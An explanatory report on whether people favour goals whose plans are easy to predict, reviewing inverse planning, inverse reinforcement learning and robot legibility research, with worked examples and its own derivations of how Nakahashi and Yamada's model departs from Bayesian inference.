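# Do people attribute goals whose plans are easy to predict, and what would that do to learning from demonstrations?

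## Inferring goals and rewards from behaviour

The plan predictability bias is a proposed tendency in how people infer others' goals. It would lead them to favour goals whose plans are easy to predict from the actions so far, more than correct inference warrants. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) introduced the idea in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias*, using a puzzle about a robot and two doors.

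Nakahashi and Yamada describe maps with an orange door and a green door, each of which opens only with a key of its own colour. A robot has to assemble the key from three types of part that lie about the map, and someone who watches the first stretch of its path has to say which door is its goal. On the first map this is easy. A robot heading for the orange door would have collected the three parts in the upper half and gone through, but this robot did something else, so its goal must be the green door. The same reasoning favours green on the second map, because the robot could have gathered the orange parts by a shorter path than the one it took. Yet Nakahashi and Yamada say that people often answer orange on this map, though they offer this as an intuition and report no measured answers for the two-door maps. They suggest that because many plans lead to each door and nobody can evaluate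 them all, people consider only the few plans they can easily predict.

Do people attribute goals whose plans are easy to predict, even when another goal explains the actions better? If so, how would this affect a machine that learns what people want from records of human behaviour?

A goal, in the basic sense used in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), is the objective of bringing about a particular state of the environment, such as the robot standing beyond the green door. A plan is a complete sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and one goal may have many plans. Goal attribution is an observer's judgment about what goal the actions of another, the agent, serve. From their first year, infants expect other people's actions to be goal-directed, according to a typology in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*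 (2026). The same typology distinguishes goal attribution from the fuller "theory of mind" that an observer needs when the agent acts on a false belief. The robot in the puzzle has no false beliefs, so goal attribution is enough there.

### Inverse planning

An observer can rarely be sure of someone's goal from their actions alone. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand nobody saw, or she may just be erratic. To choose among these explanations, an observer needs some idea of how people with a given goal tend to behave and which goals are likely in the first place.

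Inverse planning combines the two. The observer asks, for each candidate goal, how likely a roughly rational agent with that goal would be to act as observed. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right is the likelihood, and the second is the prior, the probability of the goal before any action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and divides each result by the total, called a normaliser, so that the probabilities add up to one. Nakahashi and Yamada assume no prior knowledge about the agent's goal, so all priors are equal and the posterior depends only on the likelihood.

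Where a goal has several plans, the likelihood contains a sum over them:

P(actions | goal) = Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal)

In a hypothetical example, an agent with a certain goal would follow plan 1 with probability 0.8 and plan 2 with probability 0.2, and the observed actions have probability 0.1 under plan 1 and 0.9 under plan 2. The likelihood of the goal is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. An observer who never thought of plan 2 would put it at 0.1, less than half the correct value. Leaving out plans can therefore change which goal the observer infers.

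Something still has to supply the probabilities of the actions. A perfectly rational agent would always take the best option, but then a single misstep would give a goal a likelihood of zero. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a form of noisy optimality. The agent chooses each option with probability

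P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / Σ exp(β × value of each available option)

The sum in the denominator again normalises the probabilities, this time over the agent's options. The parameter β measures how rational the agent is. When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the agent's choices approach the optimum.

Suppose an agent can reach goal A by a left-hand route of 10 steps or a right-hand route of 12. Each step has a reward of −1, so the values are −10 and −12. With β = 1, the agent goes left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and right with probability 0.12. With β = 2, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02. Only the difference between the values matters, so routes of 110 and 112 steps would give the same probabilities.

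If we add a goal B that is equally far by both routes, an agent who wants B goes right half the time. For an observer with equal priors and β = 1 who sees the agent go right, the likelihoods are 0.12 for A and 0.5 for B, so the posterior for B is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), about 0.81. The observer favours B because the agent passed up a better route to A, even though the right-hand route was not especially good for B. The same reasoning supports the green door on the second map. The prior can still outweigh this evidence. If the observer had given A a probability of 0.9 beforehand, the posterior for B would be only 0.32.

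β is part of the observer's model and need not match how rational the agent actually is. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, interpret it as the level of rationality that an observer attributes to the agent. An observer who thinks the agent plans poorly uses a low β and draws weaker conclusions. In the two-route example, though, lowering β only moves the posterior for B from 0.81 back towards the prior of 0.5, and never makes A more probable than B. Doubts about the robot's competence could similarly make an observer less sure of green, but a firm preference for orange would need a further explanation.

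The exponential form is convenient, but it also has a theoretical basis. Nakahashi (2022), in *Human-Agent Teaming with Implicit Guidance*, points out that it is the logit model of behavioural economics, and that it follows if people choose the option with the highest utility after a random error from a Gumbel distribution is added to each utility. The form is still in use. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) combines the same Boltzmann likelihood with Bayes' rule to model how people infer both the goal and the beliefs of another player in a treasure-hunting game.

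### Why the observer may be more limited than the agent

Bounded rationality, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon, holds that people fall short of the ideal solution because they reason with limited time, memory and computing power. Work on "computational rationality", the tradition in which *More Than Irrational* (2025) places itself, goes further and treats apparent irrationality as the result of rational methods run on limited resources. These limits affect anyone who plans, but Nakahashi and Yamada's argument depends on the stronger claim that they affect an observer more than the person being observed.

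The reason is that an agent plans only for its own goal, while an observer computing the likelihood of a single path has to work out what a rational agent would have done for every goal on the list. Suppose the robot's map held two copies of each orange part and two of each green part, and the robot could collect parts in any order. The orange key could be made from 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets of parts, each fetched in any of 6 orders, which gives 48 plans for the orange door. The green door would also have 48. A robot heading for the green door would have 48 plans to compare, while its observer would have 96, or 480 if there were ten such doors.

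Baker and colleagues likewise call inverse planning "significantly more difficult than forward planning". They write that the problem is ill-posed, and that solving it takes strong prior knowledge and a search through a possibly very large space of interpretations. The search is demanding for computers too. Ying and colleagues calculated the posteriors for all observable paths in advance so that their model could look them up during the game. They also suppose that reasoning about another mind takes people effort, and that people may prefer to explore for themselves when the effort outweighs the expected benefit.

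All this makes it plausible that observers take shortcuts, but it doesn't show which ones. An observer short of time might consider a few random plans, look only at the agent's last move, or rely on the prior, and none of these is a preference for predictable plans. Nakahashi's descriptions of the bias vary a little. The 2018 paper describes a preference for plans that are easy to predict, while the 2022 dissertation describes people inferring intentions in a way that makes their own inference easier, and suggests that this may be a kind of egocentric bias. The dissertation's description covers many more shortcuts.

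The case for green assumes that the robot plans well. If the robot had overlooked the shorter way to the orange parts, an observer who answered orange would be right, though perhaps for a bad reason. Judging whether an observer is biased means comparing the answer with what the evidence supports, which requires some assumption about the agent.

### From goals to rewards

A goal is a coarse description of what someone wants. A reward function is more detailed. It assigns a number to every state of the environment, or to every step from one state to the next, so it can express that an agent wants the green door, dislikes mud and would give up a little to save time. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A goal can be treated as a special case of a reward function. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, each action carries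 a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. The data for IRL are demonstrations, which record the states an agent passed through and the actions it took in each. An agent who supplies demonstrations to a learner is called a demonstrator. Engineers use IRL when they find it hard to write down a reward that reliably produces the behaviour they intend, and biologists have used it to study animals. Skalse and Abate point out that the standard of success depends on the purpose. An inferred reward only has to help with the copying if the aim is to copy a skill, but it has to match a person's real preferences if the aim is to learn what that person wants.

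The kinship with inverse planning is close enough that Baker and colleagues use both names for what observers do. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make it explicit. They start with a prior over reward functions, let the likelihood of each demonstrated action grow exponentially with its value under a candidate reward, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

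This formula becomes the one for inverse planning if "goal" replaces "reward" and "actions" replaces "demonstrations". The value of an action here is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. The learner therefore has to solve a planning problem to score even one candidate reward function, which Ramachandran and Amir call "an expensive operation". To save computation, they move between neighbouring reward functions and adjust the previous solution when it stops being optimal, since the new solution usually differs only slightly.

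In practice, psychologists often infer which of a few goals someone has, while an IRL algorithm may face a continuous range of rewards. Inverse planning can also estimate more than rewards. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses it to estimate the parameters that govern how someone with limited resources thinks ahead.

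IRL inherits the ambiguity of the woman in the street, in a worse form. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of it:

- A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the demonstrator did.
- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged.
- Two substantively different rewards may both make the observed behaviour optimal, so that the record cannot separate them.

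Assuming Boltzmann rationality removes only some of the ambiguity about a person's rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the predicted choice probabilities as doubling the rationality parameter β, so a learner that does not know β cannot tell whether the person has strong preferences or chooses carefully.

More data of the same kind may not help, so choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour requires a further assumption or criterion. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem "degeneracy" and proposed picking the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir used a prior over rewards, which should concentrate near zero if most states probably have negligible reward, or favour a few high rewards and many low ones if the task is to reach a goal. They also proved that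 Ng and Russell's original algorithm, given complete and optimal behaviour, returns the most probable reward under one particular prior of the first kind, which means that the algorithm already relied on an implicit assumption about rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reports that the common response is still to add assumptions until one answer remains, but instead maps how much ambiguity each set of assumptions leaves.

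Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard models of behaviour, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. In a new environment the ambiguity may cause harm, because rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old environment may lead to different behaviour in the new one.

### Biased demonstrators and biased observers

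Every such inference assumes a model of how people act on their preferences, but no simple model predicts people's behaviour exactly. This mismatch is called misspecification. For instance, most IRL algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral towards risk, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount closer to hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error about the discount rate can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

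Those biases affect how demonstrators act. For example, a traveller might take a slow direct train because working out a faster route with connections is too much trouble. Skalse and Abate use a similar choice to illustrate bounded rationality. The recorded trip really does depart from the best plan, and a learner that assumes near-perfect planning may conclude that the traveller dislikes changing trains. A better model of the traveller would correct this error.

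The plan predictability bias is in the observer. Even if the robot in the puzzle plans perfectly and its movements are recorded without error, a person watching may name the wrong door as its goal. A better model of the robot would not correct this mistake, because the person makes it when interpreting the path. The mistake also does not automatically affect an algorithm that works directly from the robot's recorded movements. It can affect learning only if human judgments about goals enter the process, or if demonstrators change what they do because they expect someone to be watching.

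## What makes a plan predictable

People can work around a robot more easily if they can tell what it will do next. Roboticists have been trying to define predictable behaviour for more than a decade but have not agreed on terms. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, complained that researchers used words such as "explicable", "legible" and "predictable" with "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting, semantics".

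For the plan predictability bias, what matters is the probability that an observer gives to a plan after seeing how it begins:

P(plan | actions so far)

Nakahashi and Yamada define predictability for a puzzle in which the observer does not know the robot's goal, whereas much of the work in robotics assumes that the observer knows it.

### Two plans on a small grid

A hypothetical layout helps distinguish the notions. A robot moves on a grid, one cell at a time and never diagonally. The near target is one cell below the robot. The left target is two columns to the left of the near target and one row below it, and the right target is its mirror image across the robot's column. The far-left target is one cell beyond the left target.

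The robot has one of two goals. The trio goal is to visit the near, left and right targets, and the pair goal is to visit the left and far-left targets, both in any order. A plan is the order in which the robot visits the targets. The observer considers both goals equally likely at first and assumes the robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, where each step reduces the reward by 1.

The two shortest plans for the trio goal start with the near target. Near–left–right and near–right–left each take 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 steps. Left–near–right and right–near–left take 10 steps, and left–right–near and right–left–near take 11. The pair goal takes 5 steps if the robot visits the left target first and 6 if it visits the far-left target first.

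Suppose the robot's goal is the trio. The table compares two of its plans.

| Measure | Meaning | Near–left–right | Left–near–right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Probability of the plan, given the goal | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 1-predictability | Probability of the rest of the plan, given the goal and the first target | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Legibility | Probability of the true goal, given the first target | 1.00 | 0.10 |
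| Explicability | Minus the extra steps compared with the nearest expected plan | 0 | −2 |
| Efficiency | Fewest possible steps divided by steps taken | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Ease of the goal | Fewest steps that achieve the goal | 8 | 8 |
| Plan predictability with the goal unknown | Probability of the plan, given only the first target | 0.50 | 0.07 |

### When the observer knows the goal

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, treat the predictability of a plan as its probability given the goal:

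P(plan | goal)

They calculate it with the Boltzmann formula, where the options are the plans for that goal and the value of each is minus its cost. The normaliser is the same for all these plans, so the lowest-cost plan is always the most predictable before the agent has moved. That is why *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) can treat the lowest-cost path as the most predictable. But the lowest-cost plan may still be hard to predict. Near–left–right has a probability of only 0.42 because near–right–left has the same cost.

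Whether an efficient plan is predictable also depends on what the observer expects. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measure efficiency as the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. They equate this ratio with predictability only by assuming that observers find rational actions predictable. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, are wary of assuming that a person and a robot have the same idea of cost. They propose collecting demonstrations of the motion that people would choose or endorse, and using these to estimate what people expect, for example by inverse reinforcement learning.

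Once the agent has taken its first t actions, the relevant quantity is what Fisac and colleagues call t-predictability:

P(remaining actions | goal, first t actions) = exp(−β × remaining cost) / Σ exp(−β × remaining cost of each way to finish)

With t = 0 this is ordinary predictability, but after one move it can favour a different plan. If the robot starts with the near target, it can visit the other two in either order, and both orders take 7 more steps, so an observer who knows the goal has no reason to expect one over the other. If it starts with the left target, near–right takes 6 more steps and right–near takes 7, so the observer can expect near–right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. To make the rest of its plan easier to predict after one move, the robot should therefore go left first, even though this adds two steps.

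The sum in this formula covers every way to finish, but inefficient ways add little to it. When Fisac and colleagues kept only the few most efficient ways, their program still chose the same 1-predictable plan in 242 of 270 random layouts. A person who thinks of only a few good continuations may therefore judge predictability quite well, at least when they know the goal.

A simpler score leaves out costs altogether. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define it for the first part of a plan:

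predictability score ∝ 1 / number of possible completions

This score agrees with t-predictability if all completions are equally efficient. On the grid, the robot has two ways to finish the trio whether it starts with the near target or the left one, so both openings get the same score, which does not reflect the advantage of going left.

Neither measure gives a plan a higher score just for being good. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes an office robot that can move only down, left and right and cannot revisit a cell. The most predictable way for it to start is to go to a place from which only one path remains, although that path is a poor way to deliver either coffee or mail.

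### When the observer has to work out the goal

Legibility is the probability that an observer gives to the agent's true goal after seeing its first actions:

P(goal | first actions)

Legibility is the posterior probability that inverse planning assigns to the agent's actual goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it from predictability by the direction of the inference. To judge predictability, an observer infers the expected motion from a known goal, and to judge legibility, they infer the goal from the observed motion. The paper argues that the two properties are different and often contradict each other, whereas earlier writers had often described legible motion as a result of predictable motion. Its experiments supported this argument.

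In the standard example, a robot arm reaches for one of two objects standing side by side. Anyone who knew the goal would expect a straight path, but for much of the way that path could lead to either object. If the arm swings out to one side, an observer can identify the target sooner, although the path is less expected. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore average legibility over the whole movement and give early moments more weight.

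Such clarity usually makes plans slower or longer. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a user and a robot share control, legible motion raised users' average rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3, but the task took 12% longer. Persiani and Hellström found that in some planning problems the most legible plans were three to six times as long as the best ones, unless the program also penalised length.

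Legible behaviour can still be efficient. On the grid, an agent with the pair goal has no reason to visit the near target, so the efficient first move also reveals the trio goal with certainty. Going left first best conveys the rest of the plan to an observer who already knows the goal, but it misleads one who doesn't. An agent with the trio goal would go left first with probability 0.08 and one with the pair goal with probability 0.73, so the trio goal's posterior probability after that move is only 0.10.

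Explicability is about whether the behaviour fits any plan that the observer would expect. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, supposed that people understand an agent's plan by attaching a task label to each action. They trained a model on people's labels and used it to compute the explicability and predictability of new plans. The 2024 book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati uses distance instead:

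explicability score ∝ −(distance from the plan to the nearest expected plan)

If the observer expects only optimal plans, and distance from those plans is measured as extra cost, near–left–right scores 0 and left–near–right scores −2. A plan can be explicable without being predictable. Near–left–right and near–right–left both fit what the observer expects, but the observer can't tell from the first move which one the robot is following.

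Explicability also limits how far an agent can exaggerate to be legible. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa report that moderate departures from the expected path made a robot's intention clearer to novice users, but departures beyond a certain limit confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew the goal. The 2021 framework of Sreedharan and colleagues can explain this loss of confidence. In it, the observer keeps some probability that none of the goals they have in mind is right, and very odd behaviour shifts belief towards that possibility. The loss is harder to explain if legibility is only the posterior over a fixed list of goals, because an absurd detour can still be strong evidence for one goal if it would be even more absurd for the others.

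If each plan belongs to one goal, t-predictability and legibility together give the plan predictability that matters for the bias:

P(plan | actions) = P(remaining actions | goal, actions) × P(goal | actions)

For left–near–right this is 0.73 × 0.10, or 0.07. An observer who sees the robot go left and doesn't know its goal should expect it to visit the far-left target next, with probability 0.90. The sum of these probabilities over all the plans for a goal is the correct posterior for that goal. It is therefore not a bias to believe in a goal because its plans have become probable, but it is a bias if predictability affects that belief in any further way.

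How easy a goal is depends on the length of its shortest plan from the start, which is 5 steps for the pair and 8 for the trio. An observer may reasonably expect people to choose easy goals, but that expectation belongs in the prior. Ease is also different from how much is left to do, since a runner two kilometres from the end of a marathon has a hard goal but a short remaining plan.

### Do people prefer predictable behaviour?

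Fisac and colleagues tested t-predictability in an online experiment and then with physical robots. The online experiment had 200 participants, recruited through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, after 42 others were excluded for failing attention checks. Each layout had five or six targets, and a robot had to visit them all. Participants watched it visit zero, one or two targets, then clicked the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. The number of visits shown before the guess stayed the same for each participant, but every participant saw three robots. One took the shortest path, which the paper calls 0-predictable, and the other two maximised 1-predictability and 2-predictability respectively.

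The Boltzmann formula predicted well how often people would succeed. The success rates it predicted correlated with the actual rates at r = 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91), although Fisac and colleagues had set β to 1 in advance instead of fitting it to the answers. But the participants had just practised finding the quickest route through such layouts themselves, which may have encouraged them to expect short routes from the robots.

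People's predictions were closest to the robot's actual order when the robot had planned for the number of moves they saw. When they saw no moves, they predicted the shortest-path robot best, and after one move they predicted the 1-predictable robot best. After two moves, they predicted the 2-predictable robot better than the other two, but the difference from the 1-predictable robot was not statistically significant. Fisac and colleagues had chosen the 15 layouts from a larger set for their large expected gains in predictability, so the differences would probably be smaller in an ordinary setting.

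Preferences followed a similar pattern at first. When Fisac and colleagues asked people during the experiment which robot they would rather work with, those who had seen no moves preferred the shortest-path robot, and those who had seen one move preferred the 1-predictable robot. In the final ranking, the 1-predictable robot's lead over the shortest-path robot after one move was no longer significant. After two moves, participants liked the 1-predictable and 2-predictable robots better than the shortest-path robot, but showed no clear preference between the two. Some found the 2-predictable robot "easy to predict", while others complained of its "weird starting points", so people evidently cared about more than whether they could predict how a plan would end.

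The second study had 14 participants from the Berkeley community. An autonomous robot drove to five power sources to switch them off. Each participant steered a remote-controlled robot and had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the autonomous robot got there, so they had to guess its route. Everyone did four trials with a shortest-path version of the autonomous robot and four with a 1-predictable version. With the 1-predictable version, participants completed more trials and predicted the order of the sources more accurately, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The layouts favoured the 1-predictable version less than those in the online study did, because Fisac and colleagues balanced them according to which robot the online participants had predicted better.

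These results show that people can often foresee the rest of a plan and tend to like a partner whose plan they can foresee. They provide little evidence about goal attribution, because Fisac and colleagues told participants the goal in both studies. Participants also had a practical reason to prefer a predictable robot, since it made their own task easier. Someone may like working with a predictable colleague without assuming that the colleague is pursuing the goal with the most predictable plan when the goal is unclear.

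### Short remainders and few competitors

A plan can be easy to predict because little of it is left, or because the rest of it is much better than the other ways to finish. Nakahashi and Yamada's model uses the first sense, measuring predictability by the cost of the remaining plan. The second sense fits t-predictability.

The readings conflict if we move the right target on the grid three cells further to the right. After the robot has visited the left target, near–right takes 9 steps instead of 6, so it is less predictable on the short-remainder reading. But right–near takes 13 steps instead of 7, so the probability of near–right, given the trio goal, rises from 0.73 to 0.98. More generally, t-predictability depends only on differences in the number of steps, so adding the same number to every way of finishing leaves it unchanged. Fisac and colleagues give an example from motion planning,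 in which a robot designed to be predictable would take the narrower of two passages because it leaves less room for other paths.

If a predictable plan is one with few competitors, its predictability also depends on how finely we describe it. A robot that has to move three cells across and three cells down an open room has 20 shortest paths of 6 steps each, and an observer can hardly guess which one it will take. In a winding corridor 15 steps long with no branches, the observer can predict every step. But if we describe a plan only as a list of targets to visit, the robot's plan is as predictable in the open room as in the corridor.

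Either kind of predictability could distort goal attribution. Suppose goal X has two remaining plans, each with a probability of 0.3, and goal Y has one, with a probability of 0.4. X is more probable, at 0.6, but an observer who picks the goal with the single most predictable plan will choose Y. The observer makes this mistake because X's probability is split between two plans, and would make it even if the plan for Y were very long.

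Suppose an agent makes a first move that is equally likely under two goals. The first goal needs 4 more steps, which can be done in either of two equally good orders. The second needs 9 more steps, with one order clearly better than the rest. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, an unbiased observer would remain undecided after the move. An observer biased towards plans with few steps left would favour the first goal, and one biased towards plans with few competitors would favour the second. An experiment with this layout could therefore tell the two biases apart, but not if the goal with fewer steps left also had fewer ways to finish, because both biases would then favour the same goal.

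## How the plan predictability model departs from Bayesian inference

Nakahashi and Yamada formalize the bias by changing one term of inverse planning. They call the ordinary version the full inverse planning model, because it considers every plan for every goal, and their version the plan predictability oriented model.

### One changed term

The full model uses the earlier sum over all of a goal's plans:

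P(actions | goal) ∝ Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal)

The formula follows the order in which people are supposed to act: someone has a goal, chooses a plan for it and then carries out the plan. In the plan predictability oriented model,

P(actions | goal) ∝ Σ P(plan | actions) × P(plan | goal)

The model adds a factor for how predictable the plan is to an observer who doesn't know the goal. This is a strange description of the agent, since the plan now depends on the actions. Nakahashi and Yamada themselves call the implied process "unintuitive", but they think observers reason as if it were true because the actions bring a few easily predicted plans to mind. The right-hand side is no longer a real likelihood, so it is safer to treat it as a score that the observer gives each goal and then converts into a probability.

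Both factors depend on costs. The value of a whole plan is minus the length of the shortest path that carries it out, and the value of a plan already under way is minus its remaining cost. The new factor is therefore

P(plan | actions) ∝ exp(−β₃ × remaining cost)

β₃ is a separate rationality parameter that Nakahashi and Yamada treat as the strength of the bias. The 2018 paper sets it to 0.5, but Nakahashi's dissertation gives 0.4 for the same experiment. If a plan fixes the agent's actions completely, and the observer rules out every plan that doesn't begin with the observed actions, the definitions imply that β₃ = 0 turns the model back into full inverse planning and that any higher value gives extra weight to plans with little left to do.

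Nakahashi and Yamada justify the change by saying that people can hardly list every plan, but their model also sums over every plan. It gives less weight to plans that are hard to predict, so it imitates the result of considering only a few plans, but not the process.

Bayesian inference doesn't need a complete list either. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that extends its hypotheses about an agent's plan a little further with each new action. The program inferred goals accurately even when agents failed or had to backtrack. An observer with little time could approximate the full model in a similar way, so a lack of time alone doesn't explain why anyone would replace P(actions | plan) with P(plan | actions).

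### What the sums run over

These two probabilities have different normalisers. An observer compares the actions with other actions to find their probability given a plan, but compares the plan with other plans to find its probability given the actions. The normalisers in the 2018 paper do not match their probabilities, and the dissertation repeats the mismatch.

| Probability | The sum should run over | The printed sum runs over |
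|---|---|---|
| P(actions \| plan) | Action sequences | Plans for the goal |
| P(plan \| goal) | Plans for the goal | Goals |
| P(plan \| actions) | Plans | Action sequences |

Two of the sums in the formulas seem to be swapped. As written, the full model contains the probability of a plan given the goal and the actions so far, which is the t-predictability of Fisac and colleagues, and the model with the bias contains a probability of actions. This is probably a mistake in writing up the formulas, because the text describes both models clearly, but we can't tell from the formulas alone which version produced the published results.

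The intended change is easier to see later in the dissertation, where Nakahashi applies the bias to a rescue task. A person and a computer agent work as a team, and only the agent knows which of two kinds of pollution on the roads is worse. The person has to work this out from the agent's moves. Without the bias (equation 6.9), the person scores each possible preference by

exp(β × value of the observed action) / Σ exp(β × value of each action the agent could have taken)

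with all the values calculated for that preference. With the bias (equation 6.11), the numerator stays the same, but the sum runs over the preferences the agent might have. In other words, a sum over what the agent could do becomes a sum over what the agent might want. Nakahashi describes this as omitting a layer of Bayesian inference and "considering the value only of the action observed".

The earlier example with two routes shows the effect. Suppose that goal B is 14 steps away by either route.

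| | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the agent wants A | −10 | −12 |
| Value if the agent wants B | −14 | −14 |

The agent goes right. An unbiased observer compares the values within each row and, with β = 1, gives B a probability of 0.81, as before. A biased observer looks only at the right-hand column, where −12 is better than −14, and gives A a probability of 0.88. If B were 10 steps away by either route, the biased observer would give B a probability of 0.88 instead, but the unbiased observer would still give it 0.81.

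### Ignoring the alternatives

We can work out from published definitions what this omission does when someone watches a longer stretch of a path. The derivation is ours, not Nakahashi and Yamada's.

It starts from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, who define the likelihood of an observed path as the share of all routes to the goal that begin with it. Cheaper routes count for exponentially more. Adding up all the routes is difficult, so Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation that needs only the cheapest ones. With a rationality parameter added, it is

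P(actions | goal) ≈ exp(−β × total cost) / exp(−β × best cost)

The total cost is the cost of the observed path plus the remaining cost, and the best cost is the lowest cost of any route from the start. The likelihood thus depends on the extra cost, which is how much longer the agent has made the journey than necessary. The denominator represents what the agent could have done instead.

If the observer leaves out the denominator, only the total cost matters. The observed path costs the same whatever the goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals, which leaves

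score ∝ exp(−β × remaining cost)

This is the score in the plan predictability oriented model when each goal has a single plan, because P(plan | goal) is then 1.

Suppose an agent has taken 5 steps through a network of paths, the observer considers only the optimal plan for each goal, and β = 0.5.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps observed | 5 | 5 |
| Steps remaining | 3 | 5 |
| Total steps | 8 | 10 |
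| Fewest steps from the start | 7 | 10 |
| Extra steps | 1 | 0 |
| Probability from total and best cost | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Probability from remaining cost alone | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The agent's path so far is optimal for reaching B but includes a wasted step if its goal is A. The biased observer still thinks A is more likely because A is closer. The disagreement widens if the observers assume a more rational agent. With β = 2, the unbiased observer gives B a probability of 0.88 and the biased observer gives A a probability of 0.98.

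The correct comparison can also be made by measuring the agent's progress toward each goal. The agent is now 4 steps closer to A than at the start and 5 steps closer to B, so B is the better explanation. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, prove that in path-planning this comparison ranks the goals in the same order as a formula that uses every observed location. In their example, a traveller criss-crosses an airport terminal to buy a paper and get coffee, and a surveillance system needs only the entrance and the traveller's current location to rank the gates the traveller may be heading for.

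An observer can therefore forget the route and still rank the goals correctly, if they remember where it began and know the lowest cost of reaching each goal from there. Finding that cost is easy on a simple map but much harder in a puzzle like the one with the two doors, where the best plan from the start may be one of many. In the earlier count, the robot had 48 plans for each door. Once it holds one of the three parts it needs, it can choose between two copies of each remaining part and fetch them in either order, which leaves only 8 ways to finish. Considering only what remains is a smaller problem, so this shortcut is more plausible in complicated scenes than in simple ones.

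Leaving out the denominator multiplies each goal's score by exp(−β × best cost). An unbiased observer would give the same answers if their prior contained this factor, meaning they expected agents to choose goals with a low best cost. In the example, this prior would give A a probability of 0.82.

Some programs that infer goals deliberately include a milder version of this expectation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which models inferences from descriptions in words, uses a prior inversely proportional to the cost of the goal. That prior would give A a probability of 0.59 before the agent moved, but B would still be more likely after the 5 steps, at 0.54. Masters and Sardina also mention an earlier method that, in ambiguous cases, chose the goal the agent could reach at the least cost.

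People who favour A may thus believe, perhaps rightly, that most agents pursue easy goals. Asking them before the agent moves would not separate the two explanations, because the remaining cost and the best cost are then the same and both explanations predict a preference for A. A better test would be to choose the agent's goal by tossing a coin in front of the observer. Someone who merely expected easy goals should then give up that expectation, while someone who ignores the agent's alternatives should still favour A. These predictions have not been tested.

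### Counting a plan's probability twice

Remaining cost is only one way to estimate P(plan | actions). A more careful observer might calculate the exact posterior probability of each plan, but using it in the model would still distort the result. This second derivation is also this report's own.

If the goals are equally likely beforehand and each plan serves only one goal, Bayes' rule gives

P(plan | actions) ∝ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal)

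With this in place of P(actions | plan), the score of a goal becomes

Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal)²

The plan predictability model counts P(plan | goal) twice, whereas Bayesian inference counts it once. Squaring a small probability shrinks it by a larger factor than squaring a large one, so the model gives less weight to goals with many plans, because each of their plans has only a small share of the probability.

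Bayesian inference correctly counts a plan's predictability once, which already favours goals with predictable plans. Suppose goals C and D are equally likely beforehand, and the observed actions fit the only plan for C and one of four equally likely plans for D. An agent who wanted C would certainly act this way, and one who wanted D would do so with probability 1/4. Bayes' rule therefore gives C a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 0.80. Counting predictability twice gives 1 / (1 + 1/16), or 0.94, and only the excess over 0.80 is a bias.

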